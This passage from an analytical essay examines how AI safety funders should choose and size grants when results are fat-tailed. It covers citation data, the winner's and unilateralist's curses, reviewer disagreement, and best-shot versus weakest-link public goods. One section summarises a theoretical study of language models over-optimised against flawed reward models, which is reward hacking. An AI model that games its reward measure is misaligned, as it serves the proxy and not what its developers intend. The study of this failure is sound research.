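A distribution of past results also doesn't show whether any funder could have told beforehand which options were better. If 1,000 people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the payoffs are extremely unequal, even though every ticket was worth the same before the draw.

### Citations

There is far more data on research than on charity, because every paper has a citation count. Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, examined the most cited of 2.2 million articles from 1998 to 2002, in 27 fields. A Pareto (power-law) tail failed a goodness-of-fit test in 13 fields, including computer science and mathematics, and in most of these the extremes were thinner than a Pareto curve predicts. Where the Pareto tail passed, it usually covered less than 1% of papers, and the tail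 index was between about 2.2 and 3.7. These tails are much thinner than the one for health programmes, which has an index of 1.11, and thin enough for the variance to be finite.

Thelwall and Wilson (2015), in *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, similarly found that a lognormal, or a power law with a bend near the bottom, fitted citations to articles published in 2004 in 20 subjects better than a pure power law. In an earlier analysis of 3.9 million articles, which Brzezinski summarises, the top 2% of papers in a field received on average about 13.5% of its citations. A lognormal in which the top 2% have that share has a σ of about 0.95, close to that of the wide lognormal in the comparison of a thousand options.

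Citations are much more unequal in machine learning, the field nearest to technical AI safety. Among 5,155 papers that a dozen leading AI conferences published in 2016, the top 1% received 52.7% of the citations, and a single paper received 11.6%. The bottom half received 2.8%. A Pareto distribution with an index of 1.16 would give the top 1% the same share. Citations are also concentrated among individual researchers, though less so. Of some 26,000 people who led at least one paper at these conferences between 2016 and 2020, the top 1% received 35.5% of the citations to the papers they led there.

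The gap between these figures and Brzezinski's may reflect the deep learning boom, when a few methods became standard tools for a fast-growing field. The gap also shows why citations are a doubtful measure of value. A well-known paper attracts more citations because people see it cited, and a successful researcher gains students, money and computing power that lead to further success. This process, called preferential attachment, can produce a fat tail even among papers of equal quality.

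### Does tolerance of failure fatten the tail?

If the terms of funding can change the distribution of results, then fat tails are partly a product of funding policy. The main evidence comes from two American funders of biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds scientists for years at a time with few conditions. Its first review is lenient, it renews more than 80% of appointments, and scientists who lose their funding get two years to wind down. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects and is less forgiving at renewal.

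Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They adjusted for differences in earlier publications, funding and other characteristics. They estimated that HHMI appointment led scientists to publish

- 39% more papers overall;
- 96% more papers among the most cited 1%, which count as hits;
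- 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least cited work from before the appointment.

HHMI scientists also took up newer topics, and a wider range of journals cited their work. Azoulay and colleagues read the increase in both hits and flops as a sign of riskier research. But flops rose slightly less than total output, so their share of the scientists' work hardly changed. On these estimates, HHMI funding mainly added to the upper tail.

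Nintil, a blog that covers the organisation of science, argues that the headline figure is probably too high. Before their appointment, the HHMI scientists already had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group, and by the end of their careers the ratio had risen only to 2.7, much less than a near-doubling. HHMI also interviews candidates, so it may notice promise that publication records don't show. In the same study, Azoulay and colleagues also used a simpler method, which they consider less prone to bias from existing trends, and found a 43% increase in hits. If that is right and total output rose by 39%, the scientists were mostly doing more research, and hits made up nearly the same share of it as before.

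An evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award, which funds bold research, covered the 35 scientists who won it between 2004 and 2006. Their median paper received about as many citations as the median paper by similar scientists with ordinary grants, but their average was substantially higher because of a few extremely cited papers. But the awards were expensive, and the same money spent on randomly chosen ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more citations in total. The evaluation did not compare hit papers per dollar, which is what a funder looking for extreme results would most want to know.

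### AI safety and the multiplication argument

AI safety has no common unit of benefit like the DALY, so it is hard to say what even the mean and median project achieved, let alone the top 1%. Recent attempts to rank its projects rely on judgement instead. In a review commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens chose four top ideas, including briefing policymakers on extinction risk and drafting legislation, mainly because few people do this work, it could produce results soon, and it seems achievable. The review drew partly on an estimate that there are three times as many AI governance researchers as advocates. Such figures help show where money is scarce, but they don't measure how unequal the results of past grants have been. *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* doesn't measure this either, since its simulation assumes lognormal scores.

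Without direct evidence, some AI safety researchers argue that the tails should be fat because a researcher's impact depends on factors that multiply, including time, drive, computing power, collaborators, taste in problems, intelligence and creativity. Because the factors multiply, someone with excellent taste but no time achieves nothing. The product of many such factors tends to follow a lognormal distribution.

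Evidence from charity supports part of this argument. Cost-effectiveness combines the size of an effect, the importance of what it changes and the cost of achieving it. AidGrade, which compiles studies of development programmes, found that effect sizes alone are roughly normally distributed. In DCP2 and the UK schooling data, dividing effects by costs widened the spread. Similar logic applies to a project whose steps must all succeed. A team with a 95% chance of success at each of ten steps completes the project 60% of the time, while a team with an 80% chance at each step completes it only 11% of the time.

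But multiplication alone does not guarantee a wide spread. If impact is the product of eight independent factors with equal σ, the σ of the product is only √8 times that of each factor.

| Spread of each factor (σ) | Correlation between factors | Spread of the product (σ) | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0.28 | 2% |
| 0.3 | none | 0.85 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 between every pair | 1.5 | 20% |

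In the first row, the product of eight factors is still nearly normal, and the balanced option would win the comparison of a thousand options. Applicants who have passed the same selection process may be this similar. In the third row, modest correlations nearly triple the top 1% share, because people who are strong in one factor tend to be strong in the others. The argument therefore depends on how much each factor varies among the people a funder is choosing between and how strongly the factors are correlated, but it includes no measurements of either.

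Even if the argument is right, it doesn't favour people or projects that are extreme in only one respect. As with popularity and effectiveness, the candidates with the highest product of lognormal factors are usually good at all of them.

One test is whether the factors multiply. If they do, doubling a team's computing power should raise its output by the same proportion whether its research taste is good or mediocre, whereas if they add, it should raise output by the same amount. A funder could also distinguish multiplication from preferential attachment by giving similar extra resources to randomly chosen applicants of similar quality. If early luck creates the tail, large gaps should open between groups that started out equal.

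A more direct test would measure the results of past grants. For the Pioneer Award, 94 experts rated 1,923 papers for impact and innovation. AI safety funders could ask for similar ratings of completed projects, including those that a funder narrowly rejected. Raters would have to judge how many times as valuable one project was as another, because a scale from 1 to 5 can't show a thousandfold difference. Each project would need at least two independent raters, so that their disagreements could show how much of the spread is error. If the ratings were accurate, about 50 projects would be enough to distinguish a σ of 0.4 from a σ of 1, though not a lognormal from a Pareto.

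## Can anyone pick the extreme winners in advance?

Even if AI safety projects differ in value as widely as health programmes do, a funder benefits from those differences only by recognising the best projects before they start. Rose Hadshar raised this problem in the comments on *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*.

### Choosing with blurred scores

Hadshar was considering projects against pandemics. Some mainly reduce the risk of human extinction, others mainly bring everyday health benefits, and the two are hard to compare. Hadshar accepted that if scores are lognormally distributed, someone who cares equally about both goals should choose the project that does best on one. But it is hard to tell a project at the 70th percentile from one at the 99th. A funder who aims for an extreme may therefore end up with a project that is mediocre on one goal and useless on the other. Aiming for both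 may instead yield a project that is mediocre on both, which is slightly better.

niplav disagreed, and modelled a poor judge as someone who picks at random from the top 30% on the chosen axis. Because the frontier sags, niplav argued, such a pick would still be quite good on that axis and middling on the other. Picking from the overlap of the two top-30% groups would give projects that are good on both, but niplav doubted that anyone can do this.

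Hadshar answered that if a funder can pick from the overlap, the model seems to favour the best of both worlds every time. Hadshar gave three examples. Portable air cleaners have large everyday benefits. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, and installing them in bunkers mainly reduces extinction risk. Making far-UVC commercially viable looks fairly good on both counts. Many people would choose this third project, and Hadshar asked whether fat tails should change their minds.

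The exchange ended there, but we can calculate what niplav's model implies. The table gives the average sum of the two scores for an option picked at random from each group, using three distributions from the comparison of a thousand options.

| Random pick from | Normal | Wide lognormal | Pareto (index 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30% on one axis | 1.2 | 5.4 | 9.7 |
| Top 30% on both axes | 2.3 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
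| For comparison: the typical best option on one axis | 3.2 | 25 | 129 |

The overlap does best in every column, and it would with any other independent scores, because the second filter adds as much as the first. Hadshar is therefore right about niplav's model. A funder who can apply a rough test on each axis can apply both to the same list, and about 90 of 1,000 independent options pass both. niplav's doubt is more reasonable for a short list, because with ten options there is a 39% chance that none passes both.

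The last row shows that, with Pareto scores, a funder who can only identify the top 30% loses more than nine-tenths of what the best specialist offers.

Most funders can probably do better than a single cut-off. For lognormal scores with lognormal errors, there is a simple way to express how good their judgement must be. Let r be the correlation between the logarithms of the estimates and of the true scores. A project's expected score, given its estimate, is then also lognormal, but with a smaller spread:

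σ(usable) = r × σ(true)

With 1,000 options, the specialist and the balanced option tied at a spread of about 0.4. If the true spread is 1, the specialist is therefore better only if the funder's estimates have a correlation above about 0.4 with the truth. The more pessimistic correction to the health data gave a true spread of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.5. Multiplying these gives a usable spread of 0.43, so the two options nearly tie even though the programmes differ a great deal.

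### The winner's curse

A funder who picks the project with the highest estimated value will also tend to be disappointed by it. Economists know this problem from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that it arises whenever someone chooses the option with the highest estimate.

Suppose three projects are all worth zero. A funder estimates each one with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1 and is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the funder who picks that project expects about that much and gets zero. With 30 such projects, the average disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest introduces a bias because a project with a lucky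 error is more likely to come first.

Real differences between projects reduce the problem. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures for three projects whose true values are equally spaced. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the funder picks the best project 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22). When they are three standard deviations apart, these figures are 98% and 0.07.

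The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, meaning what the funder would have expected of such a project before evaluating it. If true values and errors are both normal, the expected true value is

prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = σ²(true) / (σ²(true) + σ²(error))

If both standard deviations are 1, w is one half. With a prior of 0, an estimate of 4 then implies a true value of about 2.

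If all the estimates are equally reliable and start from the same prior, this correction leaves the ranking unchanged. The funder should still choose the project with the highest estimate but expect less from it. When reliability varies, the correction can change the choice. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities, half of them well studied and half speculative. True effects had a spread of 100 lives per million dollars in both groups, but the errors in the estimates had a spread of 50 for the well-studied charities and 200 for the speculative ones. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Funding the top well-studied charity would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

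In that simulation, w is 0.8 for the well-studied charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. But if the speculative charities' true effects were also four times as widely spread, w would be 0.8 for both groups, and the speculative ones would no longer need higher estimates. An estimate of an unproven research programme's value therefore deserves distrust only to the extent that errors in such estimates are large compared with the real differences between programmes of that kind.

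Funders may also not know which of their estimates are reliable. A 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, cited in a comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, found that in such cases the top performers may not be the best. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for half of the estimates and 4 for the other half, but nobody knows which estimates are which. A project with an estimate of 2 is then worth 0.79 on average, but one with an estimate of 4 is worth only 0.26, because its estimate almost certainly comes from the unreliable half. The commenter worried that something similar happens when people compare AI safety research with cash transfers to poor families.

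To apply the correction, funders need to know the spread of true values and the spread of errors, but they observe only the two combined. According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for the winner's curse, partly for this reason and partly because it thinks its scrutiny of top charities already reduces the problem. But it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes largely from follow-ups to one experiment. AI safety funders have no comparable experiments.

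### When value and error have different tails

When value and error are both normally distributed, a funder can trust the same fraction of every estimate, however high. If only the value has fat tails, the funder can trust a larger fraction of very high estimates, and if only the error does, a smaller one. The table compares four cases, all with a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both value and error. The fat-tailed curve is Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve in the middle and has tails like a Pareto distribution with an index of 3.

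| True value | Error | Expected value if the estimate is 4 | If it is 10 | If it is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Fat-tailed | Normal | 2.7 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| Normal | Fat-tailed | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fat-tailed | Fat-tailed | 2 | 5 | 10 |

In the second row, a normal error almost never reaches 20. A true value of 20 is rare but much more likely, so an estimate of 20 is nearly all true value. In the third row, an error of 20 is much more likely than a true value of 20, so the same estimate is nearly all error. A project with an estimate of 4 is a better choice there than one with an estimate of 20.

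The last row has the same averages as the first, but they mean something different. By the catastrophe principle, one of the two quantities makes up nearly all of a very high estimate. A project with an estimate of 20 is therefore about equally likely to be worth nearly 20 or nearly nothing. A further check that could distinguish these possibilities would be very valuable.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of the second and third rows. They were studying how developers train language models to earn high scores from a reward model, which measures imperfectly what people want. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let V be the true value, X the error, and V + X the estimate. One theorem assumes that

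- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, like the lognormal and the Pareto;
- the tail of V is sufficiently thinner than the tail of X, so that P(V > t) divided by P(X > t) still goes to zero after multiplication by t^p, for some p above 1.

If both tails are Pareto, the last condition means that the tail index of V must be larger than that of X by more than 1. The theorem then says that

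E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

In the catastrophic case, as a funder raises the bar t, the projects that pass are eventually no better on average than projects chosen at random.

The companion theorem covers errors with tails so thin that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, as with the normal distribution. If V is independent of X and has a finite mean and no upper limit, V's expected value grows without limit as the bar rises. An earlier post by Thomas and Kwa, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, concludes that people shouldn't optimise too hard for a measure with fat-tailed errors, but can go "full speed ahead" if the errors are thin-tailed.

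Both theorems depend on independence, and Kwa and colleagues think this assumption often fails in practice. They give an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary options, those with V between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. An estimate above 4 is nearly 600 times as likely to come from an ordinary option as from one that is really worth more than 4. As the bar for the estimate rises, the expected value of V tends to 1, not to 0 as they say, because the ordinary options that pass a very high bar are the best of the ordinary ones. But it never goes above 1, even though every tail is thin. For a funder, the example describes a field where excellent projects are easy to assess and ordinary ones are easy to oversell.

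Dependence between the error and the true value can also help. Estimates of cost-effectiveness usually multiply several guesses, so their errors scale with the true value. If value and error are both lognormal with a spread of 1, an estimate of 100 times the median typically implies a true value of about 10 times the median, and an estimate of 10,000 times the median implies about 100 times. The funder should discount the estimates heavily, but higher ones are still better. The catastrophic case is a greater danger where a mistake, such as an error in the central argument of a theory program, can make a worthless project look brilliant.

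### Projects that do harm

In the cases discussed so far, the worst outcome has been a wasted grant. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers projects that may do harm and that any one of several people can start alone. One example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have released rabbits earlier, but it took only one person who thought it was a good idea.

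In their model, each agent wants to serve the common good and acts if their own estimate of the project's value is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. As with the winner's curse, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which becomes more misleading as the number of estimates grows.

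Agents who can't confer can protect themselves by requiring a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The table shows how this and other rules perform with four agents.

| The project goes ahead if | Chance if its value is −1 | Chance if its value is +1 |
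|---|---|---|
| any one estimate is above 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| any one estimate is above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| the average estimate is above 0 | 2% | 98% |
| all four estimates are above 0 | 0.06% | 50% |

The last rule, which gives each agent a veto, creates the same curse in reverse. The most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, so half of the good projects don't go ahead.

How much this matters for AI safety depends on how often projects do harm. In the comments on Linch (2023), *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Austin of the funding platform Manifund compared funding work on humanity's long-term future to investing in very young companies. Such an investor can accept 99 failures and mainly needs to avoid missing the one company that grows a thousandfold. Jeff Kaufman replied that the investor can lose only the money, whereas a grant could do harm by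 paying for combative and unconvincing outreach, or for someone who handles dangerous information badly.

Austin agreed that the risk is real and illustrated it with two sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth about zero. Funding everything gives a total of 600. Screening out the four harmful projects would add 400, but screening is worthwhile only if the winner has at least a 60% chance of passing. In the second set, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each. Funding everything gives −1,000, so even rejecting every project would be better.

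Austin's intuition is that the best projects are much better than the worst are bad, as in the first set. Ben Pace's case for high-variance strategies needs a similar assumption. Ngo's *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* describes and disputes Pace's argument that small groups can now have far more extreme effects than before the industrial revolution, and that people should therefore make a serious effort to use high-variance strategies. But a higher-variance strategy is better on average only if its good extremes outweigh its bad ones, and small groups of committed people have also led disastrous revolutions.

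AI safety funders disagree even about which projects are harmful. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, by a grantmaker who funds individuals and small organisations, calls most interpretability research harmful to fund. Interpretability researchers study how AI models work internally, and the grantmaker expects their results to make AI more powerful before they make it safe. Others fund the same research as a central part of AI safety. Similarly, Linch describes an application to the Long-Term Future Fund that had endorsements and many fashionable terms, but the fund couldn't distinguish the proposed project from ordinary work on making AI more capable.

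If the grantmaker is right about interpretability, much of the field's money does harm, which looks more like Austin's second set. If the grantmaker is wrong, a funder who follows this advice gives up progress. Neither side has measured the effects that would settle the question. A funder can accept many failures where a failed project has little effect, but needs the table's stricter rules where failure could speed up dangerous work or discredit good work.

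### Reviewers who disagree

Reviewers can use track records to predict success to some extent. The scientists the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed had already produced more hits than the comparison group, and they continued to do so afterward, though the institute's support may explain part of their later success. Linch says that mediocre results from an earlier grant are perhaps the most common reason for rejection among those listed in the post.

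But past success is a less reliable guide to impact. Ngo points out that if Facebook had not become the leading social network, MySpace would have, and that Leibniz would have made many of Newton's contributions without him. Success can therefore have a much fatter tail than the difference people and companies make. Ngo also warns that someone who has exploited one excellent idea may not be exceptional at finding others.

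Reviewers also make mistakes about individual projects. Linch was investigating some minor warning signs about one applicant when another funder awarded the grant. As far as Linch could later tell, none of the worries came true. Two funders turned down Austin's project Manifold before the blogger Scott Alexander supported it, and Austin admits it looked "pretty sketchy" at the time. These stories show that reviewers can disagree about good projects. But people tend to remember and retell such stories, so we can't infer from them how often a project that divides reviewers turns out to be good.

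One response is to fund projects that at least one reviewer loves, instead of those with the best average score. A breakthrough can get a low average score if only one reviewer has the background to recognise it. The average did better than a single enthusiast in the previous table, but those results were calculated for normally distributed errors and projects of modest value.

Suppose 1% of proposals are breakthroughs worth 1,000 units and the rest are worth 5. A reviewer is enthusiastic about a breakthrough 30% of the time and about an ordinary proposal 3% of the time. If exactly one of four independent reviewers is enthusiastic, the chance of a breakthrough rises from 1% to 3.7%, and the proposal is worth about 41 units on average. If none is enthusiastic, it is worth about 8. A funder should prefer a proposal that one reviewer is enthusiastic about to one that all four find merely sound.

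This result depends on two ratios. If reviewers were enthusiastic about ordinary proposals as often as about breakthroughs, one enthusiastic reviewer would not be evidence of a breakthrough. If 1% of proposals were disasters worth −1,000 and attracted enthusiasm as often as breakthroughs do, they would cancel the expected gain from breakthroughs. The rule therefore suits research that is hard to understand but safe to try, and is dangerous for projects that critics say would do damage.

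Regranting applies a similar rule. A donor gives several people their own budgets, and any one of them can fund a project without convincing the others. *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few good opportunities that others miss. But this independence also recreates the unilateralist's curse, since a harmful project needs only one person to fund it.

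### Deferring to other funders

A funder who finds an attractive project that nobody has funded has to ask why. Linch lists several possibilities: other funders never saw it, rejected it for bad reasons, rejected it for reasons that don't apply to the new funder, or rejected it for good reasons. If good reasons are common, a funder who concentrates on neglected projects will tend to end up with projects that better-informed funders refused, a problem economists call adverse selection.

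We can estimate its size with the earlier normal model, in which value and error both have a standard deviation of 1. If a funder estimates a project's value at 2, the project's expected value is 1.

| What the funder learns about others | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| One equally accurate funder looked, and estimated less than 1 | 0.67 |
| Three such funders looked independently, and each estimated less than 1 | 0.31 |
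| The project is unfunded, and there was an even chance that one such funder had looked | 0.89 |

*My Grantmaking Strategy* argues that adverse selection is unimportant, because many of the best cheap opportunities go unfunded while large sums go to prestigious projects. This implies that the last row is closer to reality than the third. That may be true of small grants to unknown people, whom few funders have assessed, but it is less plausible for a well-known project that has applied everywhere.

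A commenter on the same post notes, however, that funders who defer too much to each other count the same evidence twice. If the first of the three funders rejected a project and the other two copied that decision, the expected value is 0.67, but a funder who treats the three rejections as independent will estimate 0.31. Linch accepts that closely coordinated funders are more likely to make the same mistakes, and that a network of independent funders might rescue unusual but excellent projects.

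Asking other funders what they think of a project would often be better than guessing. Linch's fund found that several donors had backed projects because they were confident the fund would support them, when it had already rejected some of those projects. But checking takes time, and Austin estimated that Manifund had consulted other funders on only two of about 20 grants. Applicants' privacy also limits what funders can share. One commenter objected that a private network would spread subjective judgments that each funder should make independently.

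In reply to such concerns, Linch proposed that funders share what others can't easily find out, such as the unpublished results of an earlier grant or an outside expert's opinion that a supposedly new method is standard. They would keep their judgements of public research to themselves. Each funder would then have better evidence and still estimate independently, the condition under which averaging four opinions worked so well.

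## When does half the effort buy less than half the result?

A funder who has chosen a project still has to decide how much to give it. As with the theory program and the policy project, splitting a budget makes sense only if half the money buys at least about half the result. For research, that depends largely on how much anyone knows about how hard the problem is.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

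It is much harder to estimate the cost of a working fusion reactor, or of a concrete description of human values, than the cost of giving every child a laptop. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a simple model for one-off problems of the harder kind. Each problem has a difficulty D. Spending D solves it completely, and spending any less achieves nothing.

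If everyone knows D, the response curve is a single step. Suppose D is 800 researcher-years. A programme of 1,000 researcher-years then succeeds, and two separate programmes of 500 both fail. But nobody knows D in advance, and averaging over its possible values turns the step into a slope. Cotton-Barratt considers people who are unsure even of the order of magnitude, in the sense that no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing D. As an approximation, D is then equally likely to fall within any doubling between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of success after spending z is

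ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If x is 10 researcher-years and y is 100,000, every tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and every doubling adds 7.5. A programme of 1,000 researcher-years has a 50% chance and one of 500 has a 42.5% chance, so half the effort gives 85% of the chance of success. With two such problems of equal value, a funder with 1,000 researcher-years can expect 0.85 solutions from splitting them evenly and only 0.5 from concentrating on one problem. Ignorance about difficulty therefore favours spreading effort across problems. The case for putting everything into one project is stronger when the funder knows roughly where the threshold lies.

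Under the formula, halving the budget lowers the chance of success by a fixed number of percentage points, which is exactly half of the total when the budget z is four times the lowest plausible difficulty x. Below that threshold (40 researcher-years in the example), half the budget gives less than half the result, so a funder should avoid splitting it. If the budget is less than twice the lowest plausible difficulty, half of it achieves nothing.

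Cotton-Barratt also describes problems whose difficulty is partly known. If a task combines a puzzle of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of predictable work, it takes at least 1,000 units even if the puzzle turns out to be easy. Vaccinating the world against a new disease is like this, because distribution alone costs billions. In other cases, a slow but certain method takes, say, 100,000 units, and researchers are looking for a shortcut. Returns are then roughly logarithmic up to 100,000 units, where the chance of success jumps to 100%.

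A team that has spent z without success, and would have recognised success, knows that D is larger than z. The chance that the next unit of effort succeeds is then 1/(z ln(y/z)). In the example, the next researcher-year has a 0.022% chance after 1,000 without success, compared with 0.145% after 100. Someone with no idea of a maximum difficulty might instead use a Pareto distribution with tail index α, which makes the chance α/z. Under both formulas, an extra researcher-year is usually more likely to succeed in a new field than in an old one. The formula with a maximum reverses this after about 37,000 researcher-years, because D must then lie in the small range that remains. That reversal is only as reliable as the guess about the maximum.

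### Best shot, sum and weakest link

When several groups work on the same problem, the result also depends on how their contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for public goods, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped provide them.

- **Sum:** the total is what all the contributions add up to, as with donations to a famine fund.
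- **Best shot:** only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same cure.
- **Weakest link:** only the smallest contribution counts, as when each village maintains its own stretch of a dyke.

The table shows what happens to projects that score 50 on average, with normally distributed scores and different amounts of spread.

| Projects | Best shot | Sum | Weakest link |
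|---|---|---|---|
| 10, no spread | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| 10, standard deviation 5 | 58 | 500 | 42 |
| 10, standard deviation 15 | 73 | 500 | 27 |
| 100, standard deviation 15 | 88 | 5,000 | 12 |

Spread doesn't affect the expected sum. Under best shot, greater spread can make up for a lower average. Ten projects with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 15 have an expected best score of 63, higher than the 58 in the second row. Under weakest link, the same change would be very harmful, because it would cut the expected lowest score from 42 to 17. Adding independent projects also helps under best shot and hurts under weakest link.

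Fat upper tails strengthen the pattern under best shot. For ten draws from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5 and a minimum of 1, the mean is 3 and the best draw averages about 12.6. The worst draw averages about 1.07, so the fat tail adds almost nothing under weakest link.

The rules also differ in how much half the effort achieves. If each of ten teams has an independent 10% chance of finding a cure, at least one succeeds 65% of the time. With five teams, the chance is 41%, so half the effort produces nearly two-thirds of the result. Now suppose ten stretches of dyke each have an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that all of them hold is 35%. Making five of them perfectly safe raises it by 24 percentage points to 59%, and making the other five safe raises it by another 41 points to 100%.

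### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

Finding an alignment method, a way to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, looks mostly like a best-shot problem, since one team's discovery could serve everyone even if every other team failed. That favours funding varied and ambitious approaches over safe variations on the same idea. But someone has to recognise which method is best. If a flawed method can look better than a sound one, trying more methods can make it more likely that a flawed one is chosen, a problem known as the winner's curse. A method may also need several parts that all have to work, even though the teams are competing to find the best method overall.

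Getting every developer to use the method is closer to a weakest-link problem if one unsafe system could cause a catastrophe for everyone. How close depends on how many developers can build such a system and whether others could contain it. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of failure, the chance that none fails is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten.

Both problems have to be solved, so the chances of solving each one multiply. Suppose ten teams each have a 10% chance of finding a method, and ten developers each have a 10% chance of failing to use it. There is a 65% chance that at least one team finds a method and a 35% chance that every developer uses it, so the overall chance of success is about 23%. Doubling the number of teams raises this to 31%, but halving each developer's chance of failure raises it to 39%. Improving adoption helps more, relative to adding teams,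 when each team is more likely to succeed. If each team had only a 1% chance, doubling the teams would nearly double the overall chance, while halving each developer's chance of failure would multiply it by 1.7.

There is some evidence that adoption of safety methods is already a bottleneck in preventing less extreme harms. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

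Under best shot, everyone can wait for someone else to make the large contribution, and smaller contributions add nothing. Under weakest link, a contributor who does less than the others lowers the total for everyone, including themselves. Hirshleifer showed that people neglect a public good more under best shot than under the sum rule, and less under weakest link. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* by having people contribute in turn under each rule, and the results strongly confirmed it.

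For AI, this suggests that research needs outside funding most. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, make a similar point about safety in general: a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so it may rely on what others spend. They add that a powerful state may gain enough from safety to pay for it alone. That could solve a best-shot problem but not a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer's encouraging result about weakest links also holds only if every contributor wants the public good. Hirshleifer used it to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. A developer who doubts there is any danger, or who expects to profit from skimping on safety, has no such motive.

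Half the effort can even make things worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model with a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. Across a wide range of settings, a weak safety standard for the specialist alone reduces safety. This could happen if the creator does less because the law obliges the specialist to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both firms improve safety and performance together. The result comes from a theoretical model, so it shows that such a dip is possible but not how common it is. (The same question arises for partial pauses in AI development.)

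### The S-shaped survival curve

The curvature of the response curve also bears on a common argument about risk: people who expect disaster should gamble more, because they have little to lose. The usual version describes survival by its odds, the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of this ratio, so if L stands for the log-odds, the probability of survival is

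p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

If effort adds to L, the probability p follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which rises slowly at first, is steepest at 50% and then levels off. Its slope is p(1 − p), and the slope changes at the rate p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). That rate is positive below 50%, which makes the curve convex there, and negative above 50%, which makes it concave. By the coin-flip test, pessimists should therefore prefer the gamble and optimists the midpoint.

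A gamble that is equally likely to add 2 to the log-odds or subtract 2 multiplies or divides the odds by about 7.4.

| Chance of survival now | If the gamble succeeds | If it fails | Average | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.7% | 14% | 16% |
| 30% | 76% | 5% | 41% | 35% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 95% | 24% | 59% | 65% |
| 95% | 99% | 72% | 86% | 84% |

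If the chance of survival starts at 5%, the gamble nearly triples it, with at most 5 percentage points to lose and a possible gain of 23. If it starts at 95%, the same gamble nearly triples the chance of disaster, from 5% to 14%. The last column shows that someone who starts at 5% should accept the gamble even if it fails five times out of six.

### Bold play

Gambling theory has a similar result. In *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who needs to reach a fixed sum. Shepp (2009) describes the sum as a debt to the mafia, who will kill the gambler if it isn't repaid, so falling slightly short is no better than losing everything. The gambler can raise the money only at a casino whose bets favour the house. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) states that if the bets are even-money and the chance of winning each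 one is below one half, the best strategy is "bold play", always staking the whole fortune or the amount still needed, whichever is smaller.

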